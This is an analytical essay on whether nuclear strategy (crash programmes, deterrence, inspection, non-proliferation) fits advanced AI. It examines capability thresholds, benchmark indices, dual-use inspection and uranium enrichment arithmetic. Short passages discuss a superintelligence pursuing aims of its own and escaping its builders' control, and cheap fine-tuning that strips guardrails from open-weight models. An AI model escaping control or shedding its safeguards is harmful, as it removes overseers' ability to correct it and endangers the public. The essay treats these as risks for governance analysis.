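# How Advanced AI Differs from Nuclear Weapons as an Object of Strategy

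## The two things compared and the policies at stake

Nuclear strategy, which took shape after 1945, is the study of how states build nuclear weapons, threaten one another with them, refrain from using them and limit their spread. In recent years governments, AI companies and scholars have drawn on it to decide how to handle advanced AI. Writers have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. OpenAI suggests in a document on international security that the closest historical analogue to the present may be the early Cold War.

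### How engineers make a bomb and a model

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and if enough of the right material, called fissile material, sits close enough together, this chain reaction grows into an explosion in about a millionth of a second. Fissile material for a bomb is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting it is the hard part. Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium can sustain the reaction, so a state needs halls of centrifuges to concentrate them. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors produce it as they run, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Because producing fissile material limits how fast a state can build a bomb, analysts measure how close a state is to a weapon by its breakout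 time, the shortest time in which it could produce enough material for one bomb.

The next step is designing the weapon. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and its makers trusted the method enough to use it without a full test. The Nagasaki bomb squeezed a ball of plutonium with conventional explosives, which was harder to get right, and they tested that design in the New Mexico desert first. The last step is delivery. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that a state must mount the weapon on a missile or carry it by aircraft, and that export controls restrict missile technology too.

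A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building one requires specialised chips, a very large body of data, and algorithms that determine the model's structure and how it learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of development. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other material from across the internet. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips over weeks or months. Each time it makes an error, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths, called the model weights, are stored as a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Post-training refines the model, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Building a leading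 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running the model, which engineers call inference, also takes chips, and more of them than it used to. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains in AI capability has come from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each question. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Models and their abilities can spread through open weights and distillation. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires much of the other's ability at far lower cost.

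Klyman and Piliero consider it fortunate that nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on a defined process with finite physical inputs, which are centrifuges and spent fuel for weapons and advanced chips for AI. The similarity holds better for production than for the finished product. Each additional bomb needs as much fissile material as the first, but a model does not contain the chips that trained it, so its weights can be copied at almost no cost. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Sastry and colleagues for the point that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

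### Present models, AGI and superintelligence

How well the comparison holds depends on whether a writer means the models companies sell now, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (吴 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and scores models on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring a system to do most cognitive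 tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Google DeepMind defines several levels of AGI, which, according to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, range from "emerging" to "superintelligent", where a system outperforms everyone. Everyday usage is looser still. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call superintelligence.

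So people can agree on what the machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that it does. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they find that leading models already pass the first two of their three tiers of evidence, conversation and expert performance. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that they reach this conclusion by redefining the term. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark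 that puts a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. On AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work, it scored 41.4.

The nuclear comparison is weakest for present AI models. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn group AI with electricity and the combustion engine, technologies whose value to a state depends on how well they perform. They accept that superintelligence might be different because it could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

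AGI falls short of superintelligence, but much of its strategic importance comes from the possibility that it could lead there. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems help with AI research, which produces better systems that speed up the research further. If the loop runs fast, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, and the first state to take it might gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Sceptics they cite reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

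If superintelligence made it possible to override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems, it would be comparable in importance to the nuclear revolution, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. But unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could have aims of its own, so its builders would also have to ensure that it acts in line with their objectives. The same essay finds no nuclear equivalent for this difficulty. The third danger of an AI race that Rendall and colleagues describe, after being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war, is that the winner might lose control of its superintelligence.

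### The policies and who has proposed them

Seven policies make up most of what people borrow from the nuclear case.

- A crash programme is a state's all-out effort to get a technology before its rivals do, as the United States did with the bomb in the Manhattan Project.
- Deterrence prevents an act by threatening a cost that outweighs its gain.
- Sabotage damages a rival's programme before it succeeds, as Israel and the United States tried to do when they struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.
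- A non-proliferation treaty, such as the one that has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970, binds states that lack a weapon not to acquire it.
- A test ban forbids the trials that builders rely on to develop new designs.
- Inspection sends outsiders to check what a state has declared, which for nuclear material is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- International ownership takes the dangerous plants and materials out of national hands altogether, as the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

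American officials have favoured the crash programme. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The paper's first author, Dan Hendrycks, also led the work on defining AGI.

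Heads of AI laboratories have mostly favoured inspection. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution, with the IAEA as a guide. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued for a body on the IAEA's scale and suggested a domestic regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. António Guterres, as Secretary-General of the United Nations, also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA.

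Some scholars advocate the treaty and international ownership. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, propose an "NPT+" that would let advanced AI spread to a limited degree, with norms of use and shared benefits. They also revive the 1940s idea of international control. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, members would share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-member states. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls the maturity of nuclear weapons policy "a satisfactory template".

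Proposers and critics of these policies disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of AI. The commission wrote about AGI, *Superintelligence Strategy* is about superintelligence, and Horowitz and Kahn base their objections mainly on current AI.

### What scholars use the comparison for

Hatz's survey of this literature is the fullest. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, engaged sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, and made at least one recommendation.

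Works comparing AI with nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. One group studies the early years of a transformative technology. Grace, for instance, examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before there was a bomb, and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best. A second group covers international security and strategy, and includes the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Works on international institutions and agreements often discuss the IAEA, and most stress its limits as a model. The newest group draws lessons from nuclear power regulation for domestic safety, such as who should pay after an accident and which incidents a company must report.

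Hatz's central finding is that scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons for purposes that do not require the two to be closely alike. They borrow terms such as deterrence and stability to say exactly how AI differs. They also draw cautionary lessons from nuclear history. Ord, for example, documented how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that nobody should put off AI safety research in the hope that secrecy will leave time for it later. Finally, statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international body, and that precedent makes similarly drastic ideas for AI easier to raise.

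The finding is persuasive within its limits, but her selection rules bias the sample towards it. Someone who sets out to draw lessons from nuclear history will usually find some, and a critic who rejects the comparison without working through a nuclear case would not have been among the 43. The finding also does not cover a more demanding use of the comparison, which is to justify a policy. If a minister proposes an inspectorate for AI because inspection worked for uranium, AI has to resemble uranium in the ways that made inspection work, and it is not enough for the comparison to supply vocabulary or stimulate the imagination.

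The leading critics attack that use. They include Gibbons, Horowitz and Kahn, Klyman and Piliero, and several whom Hatz cites, including Stewart, Kaushik and Sepasspour. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) weigh what we can and cannot learn from eight decades of nuclear governance.

### How to test a borrowed policy

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons matters to a policy only if the policy depends on it. To judge whether a policy will work, we can list the properties it needs and check whether AI has each one fully, partly or not at all. Nuclear strategy relies mainly on seven properties: there is a clear threshold between having a working bomb and not having one; outsiders can tell military from civilian use; states own the weapons; the key material is scarce; tests are visible from abroad; the weapons are valuable to their owner even when they are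 not used; and a victim can usually trace an attack to the state behind it.

| Policy | Properties it depends on |
|---|---|
| Crash programme | A clear threshold to race towards; a state that owns the result |
| Deterrence | Traceable attacks; value in non-use; some way to see what the rival has |
| Sabotage | A threshold worth delaying; a target that is scarce or slow to replace |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Scarce material; separable military use; states in control of the technology |
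| Test ban | A test that builders need and outsiders can detect |
| Inspection | Scarce, countable material; separable military use |
| International ownership | Scarce material in few places; states able to hand it over |

A policy that passes can still fail for political reasons. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, conditions that the properties of uranium did not guarantee.

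A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has said that the United States and its competitors need an equivalent for AI.

A permissive action link for AI depends on three things. First, rivals must want each other's systems locked. That seems as true of AI as of warheads, because no government gains if a terrorist gets dangerous help from a foreign model. Second, one side must be able to explain the lock without revealing how the weapon works. AI meets this condition only partly at best, because Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies takes close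 technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. Third, the lock must keep working when someone else obtains the weapon. Klyman and Piliero report that anyone can easily and cheaply strip the usual guardrails from a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on dangerous data. They raise the same concern about closed models, but a company that keeps its model closed can still refuse a customer's fine-tuning job or cut off access. It can do neither once the model's weights are on someone else's computer. A permissive action link is therefore workable for models whose weights stay with their developer, but not for open-weight models.

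## Whether the advantage comes at a threshold or by degrees

A government that starts a crash programme, sabotages a rival's or signs a non-proliferation treaty assumes a line between states that have the weapon and states that don't. People who argue about whether AI has such a line often define the line differently.

### Lines in technology, strategy and law

A technological threshold is a point below which a device does not work at all. For fissile material, this is the critical mass. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. A military threshold is the point at which having a technology changes what other states dare to do. A legal threshold is the point at which the people who wrote a rule decided it should begin to apply.

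Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets a legal threshold by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France qualified, as did China, which first tested a device in October 1964. India exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, but it could still join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The negotiators chose a cutoff date because they wanted a closed list, although nothing about physics or the balance of power changed on that day.

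For those five states, the technological, military and legal thresholds lay close together. A successful test showed that the device worked, warned rivals and later gave the state its legal standing. AI has no comparable event, so lawmakers have to choose a proxy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, a figure it marks as speculative, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model of April 2026. These estimates put GPT-5 well over the European threshold and DeepSeek's model just under it, yet Epoch rates the two almost exactly equal in general ability.

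### What a first bomb changes

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the bomb has a military threshold and that AI, so far, does not. Their argument has four premises:

1. A state's first nuclear weapon transforms its position, even if the weapon is old and crude.
2. Most technologies work differently. An obsolete aircraft carrier or machine gun does not transform its owner's position.
3. AI is like most technologies in this respect, because what a state gets out of it depends on how well it performs.
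4. AI well short of superintelligence already has strategic value.

If all four hold, there is no definite point at which a state becomes an AI power, as there is when a state becomes a nuclear power, and rules meant to keep states from crossing a threshold have nothing to apply to.

As evidence for the first premise, they cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Two governments cared enough about the nuclear threshold to go to war over it, but Iran had no bomb, so the example supports the premise only partly. North Korea is a better example. Its first test, in October 2006, released less than a kiloton, under a tenth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and its neighbours have had to plan around a nuclear-armed North Korea ever since.

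Some states get part of the benefit of nuclear weapons without building any. Japan has enrichment technology, tonnes of separated plutonium and its own space rockets, and other governments know that it could build a bomb fairly quickly. That gives Japan some leverage over its neighbours and its American ally. But it could not threaten nuclear retaliation in a crisis that lasted only a week, so a first bomb would still make a large difference.

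The value of nuclear weapons also kept rising after the first one. A thermonuclear weapon uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite a second stage containing fusion fuel. The first full American test of the design, in November 1952, released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage weapon three years later, and in the meantime the United States had gained no lasting leverage over the Soviets.

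The number of weapons mattered too, up to a point. In mid-1948 the United States was the only nuclear power and had about fifty bombs, but the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin anyway. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans had at least seven times as many warheads as the Soviets. But President Kennedy could not count on destroying every Soviet missile, and a few surviving missiles could have destroyed American cities. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued in 1959 that deterrence depends on the weapons that would be left after an enemy struck first. Bombers on a few known airfields might invite such an attack. Missile submarines, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960, largely solved that problem because an enemy could not find them.

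"Binary" is too strong a word even for the bomb. The advantage grows slowly as a state approaches a weapon, jumps with the first one, and keeps growing until the state has a force that would survive an attack. After that, more weapons add little. These gradual gains don't undermine Horowitz and Kahn's argument, which depends only on the jump at the first weapon.

### How big a lead is

The nearest thing to a common yardstick for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks at once. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and each model gets a general ability, C. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known results, on the assumption that

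expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The scale has no maximum and is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported its record score of 174 two days later. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. At that rate, the five-point gain represents a little over four months of progress.

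Anthropic's lead lasted less than four months. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. The five-point lead had been over OpenAI's previous release, and OpenAI already had a better model almost ready. Leads this short have become normal. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) ranked Anthropic and OpenAI joint first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

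A five-point gap is also near the limit of what the index can detect. For Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, Epoch's 90 per cent range ran from 159 to 166. Epoch refits all the scores together as new results come in, so published scores later change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November its score was 169.

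Having inferior technology matters more in some uses of AI than it does in nuclear deterrence. The Soviet Union needed four years to end the American nuclear monopoly, but once it had a bomb, better American bombs did not take away its deterrent. North Korea's weapons deter today although American ones are far superior. An older AI model can likewise still do whatever it could do before, which may be all a state needs for translating documents or planning supplies. But in a contest, such as finding software flaws before the other side patches them, the model loses value when the opponent gets a better one.

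### From index points to power

None of this proves that military advantage rises as smoothly as the index. Epoch warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. A steady climb on the index can therefore accompany exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete.

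The formula also allows for jumps in particular skills. Suppose a test of breaking into some type of network has a slope of 0.5. A model 2.5 points below the test's difficulty should then score about 22 per cent, and one 2.5 points above it about 78 per cent. With a slope of 0.1, the same five-point gain would raise the score only from about 44 to 56 per cent. If the slope is steep, an intelligence service that needs that skill might find one release useless and the next a working tool, even though the overall index has moved by its usual amount.

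Office work already offers small examples of a threshold. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, which still counted as failure because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. But Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. In November, neither of the models at the top of the index met the staff standard across the tasks.

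The overall score also omits things a defence ministry would want to know. Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra overall and in mathematics but beat it at software engineering, by 167 to 164 in Lee's breakdown. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that most users would notice little difference between Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gain lies in long and difficult tasks. The score doesn't measure how many copies of a model a state can run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects a nation's power to depend on the number of its AI chips as well as on the quality of its models.

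For present AI, then, Horowitz and Kahn's third premise holds if it is amended to say that the advantage comes by degrees overall, with many small thresholds along the way, one for each task. Such a lead still has some value, mostly because it gives the leader time. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over China at about seven months and argues that even a brief lead gives the government and companies a chance to strengthen their defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

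### The case for a threshold in AI

Someone can accept everything so far and still expect a threshold later. The usual reason is the feedback loop that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. For the loop to turn a lead of a few months into something like the first bomb, four things have to be true:

1. AI can do enough of the research that people no longer hold it back.
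2. Each improvement speeds up the next by more than the remaining problems slow it down.
3. The leader gets far enough ahead, for long enough, to do something that its rivals cannot undo.
4. What it does with that time defeats their defences, including their nuclear forces.

AI has largely taken over the programming in research. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems. That is about as high as the test can measure. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, as the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explained in November.

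Models have done badly on tests of that remaining part. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided but fell short on the research. Epoch AI criticises forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizon because METR's tasks leave out much of a researcher's job, such as running five projects at once with no clear test of success.

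Such results go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye published theirs in October, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 has since solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Research can also speed up a good deal while people are still doing part of it.

Suppose AI helps with AI research, and its research ability takes a year to double the first time. If each later doubling takes four-fifths as long as the one before, the doubling times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) add up to five years, so ability would shoot upwards within that time until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, AI still helps with research but growth slows down. Much of the disagreement about an "intelligence explosion" is over which case is closer to the truth.

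The best evidence for acceleration comes from METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research done by AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

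Epoch AI's dated scores fit that estimate. Anthropic's top score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. Anthropic began the later period three points behind OpenAI and ended it less than a point ahead. The highest score by any company rose by about 12 points in the later period, and models from OpenAI and Google accounted for nearly all of that increase.

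A doubling of speed at one company does not show how much further progress will speed up. A bottleneck that nobody notices at twice the old speed could still limit progress at ten times. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch, ask how much progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. They conclude that the existing answers rest on shaky data and assumptions, and they call for experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that specialists the center brought together in July 2025 disagreed about how far automation could go.

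Faster progress widens the capability gap between two rivals even if the time lag between them stays the same. When progress runs at 14 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by about five points. At ten times that pace, it trails by nearly fifty, about twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the follower still reaches every level four months after the leader, unless the leader can slow it down. Faster progress therefore creates a threshold only if the leader can use those four months to do something irreversible. So far the signs point against such a threshold. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in about a week, at a time when Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled.

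Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for instance, wreck a rival's infrastructure through a cyberattack, but the rival would keep its nuclear deterrent. If a state had a "strategic monopoly", its rival would lose that deterrent too. They imagine AI that finds submarines in a "transparent ocean", locates every mobile missile launcher, or makes a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Any of these would negate the survivable forces that made nuclear deterrence stable, and a state that achieved one would cross a military threshold at least as important as the first bomb.

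The Modern War Institute doubts that such an advantage would last. Better sensors make forces easier to find, but AI also helps to hide them. Both armies in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that imitate the visual, radar and heat signatures of real equipment, and swarms of underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine. The institute also cites Jeffrey Ding's work on how electricity and other general technologies took years or decades to spread through an economy. A state that can absorb a technology at scale often gains more from it than the state that invented it.

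These replies are stronger for some weapons than for others. Tracking submarines throughout the ocean requires sensors in the water, and a missile shield requires interceptors, so both would take longer to build than a model would take to design them. A cyberattack requires much less manufacturing. If AI produces a sudden military threshold, it will probably appear first in cyberattack capability. That capability would give a state subnuclear dominance at most, unless it also reached the rival's nuclear command systems.

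Horowitz and Kahn's exception for superintelligence depends on a lasting first-mover advantage, and the evidence for such an advantage is much weaker than the evidence that AI is speeding up research. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union, although a superintelligence might let its owner use a similar lead faster by designing its next weapons.

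A government planning for such a threshold also has less information than the builders of the bomb had. In 1940, two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need. Their answer, less than a kilogram, was far too low, but later measurements could correct it, and the Manhattan Project had a quantity to aim for. Nobody has a comparable figure for how capable an AI system must be before a lead of a few months becomes decisive.

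## Whether civilian and military uses can be told apart

A state can train an AI model for its hospitals and later use it to plan air strikes, much as it can enrich uranium for power stations and later for bombs. Analysts call such technologies dual use. Lorries and explosives are also dual use, so the label gives very little information about how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, attribute the difference to AI's generality. Weapons are the one use of nuclear fission that dominates international politics, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is useful in nearly every industry, and they expect even armed forces to use it mostly for purposes other than weapons, such as helping commanders make decisions. They compare AI to physics doctorates, which also make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction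 but which nobody regulates as weapons.

The comparison with doctorates is weak because a state can quickly make thousands of copies of an AI system, but not of a physicist. AI is general-purpose, but that does not prove that its civilian and military uses are inseparable. Quarries and armies both use large quantities of conventional explosives, yet states have agreed limits on the military kind because artillery shells look very different from quarry charges.

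### Two scales

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe separate a technology's distinguishability from its integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the military version looks different, is developed separately, is kept in different places and takes a long time to convert. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to rise as each extra unit gets cheaper.

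When civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, cheating is hard to detect, so a state needs to inspect its rival's sites closely. Such inspections are dangerous for the rival if the technology is also highly integrated, because they can expose weapons and industries that the agreement does not cover. States can usually cope with one of these problems. They can accept intrusive inspections that would reveal little else, or do without inspectors if satellites can count the weapons. When both problems occur together, any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also be useful for spying. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

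| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| Low distinguishability | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology after 1970: no agreement |

Space technology entered the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. By then their forces also depended on satellites for many other purposes, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed through inspections could create "an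 unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the two governments worked out a detailed inspection regime for missiles in the same period.

Nuclear technology scores low on both distinguishability and integration. A finished bomb is easy to tell from civilian technology, but the plants that make its material are not. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of a plutonium programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". This is a problem for the view that the bomb is controllable because its military side is distinct. Vaynman and Volpe argue that low integration made inspection acceptable. Inspectors at an enrichment plant learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but those secrets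 all concerned nuclear technology.

AI's military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones, and the technology is widely integrated into both sectors. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) finds this ambiguity at every stage, from training to deployment, of foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products. The computing power used for climate models can also run war simulations. A model for medical diagnosis can help with battlefield triage, and one that plans commercial deliveries can plan military supply. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, cites an estimate that applications of such models could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. An inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to find out what it was for. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse this access because it would expose methods used in many other weapons and products.

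The historical evidence behind that forecast is fairly thin. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 military technologies, five of them in two separate periods, for a total of 29 episodes. Only five episodes fell in the dead zone. Four of those produced no agreement, and the other, biological weapons since 1953, produced a ban with no means of checking it. The data did not include AI. Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out enabling technologies such as electricity, which states have had little reason to restrict.

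A technology's civilian and military uses can also become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the talks failed over inspection because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviets had put their missiles in underground silos and were building larger rockets for space, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Military AI might diverge from civilian AI in a similar way, for instance if armies came to rely on small models built for particular drones. But Hickey's examples, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, use general models for military work. Armed forces were trying out both for battlefield planning in 2024.

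### How thin the nuclear line is

If civilian and military enrichment look alike from outside, inspectors need to measure the share of uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains the chain reaction. The share is 0.711 per cent in natural uranium, around 4 or 5 per cent in the fuel of most power reactors, and 90 per cent or more in the material weapon designers prefer. Centrifuges separate the feed uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste, called tails, with less.

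MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives a formula for the effort this takes. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails, and let x with the matching letter be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No atoms disappear, so F = P + W and F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W. The separative work is then

S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

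V is zero for an even mixture and grows as a material becomes purer in either kind of atom, so S measures how much sorting the plant has done. S is expressed in separative work units (SWU), and the energy and equipment a plant needs are both proportional to it.

Suppose the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. One kilogram at 90 per cent then needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218 kilograms of feed, and

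S ≈ 1.76 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU.

If the operators pause at 4 per cent, they need 24.2 kilograms of this material for each kilogram of the final product. Each of those kilograms takes 5.28 SWU to make, or 128 SWU in all, which is already about two thirds of the 193 SWU. The same calculation for other stopping points gives the following.

| Uranium-235 | Mass needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
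|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4% | 24.2 kg | 128 SWU | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because that is when the plant removes most of the unwanted atoms. The plant has discarded 194 of the original 218 kilograms by the time the rest reaches 4 per cent uranium-235.

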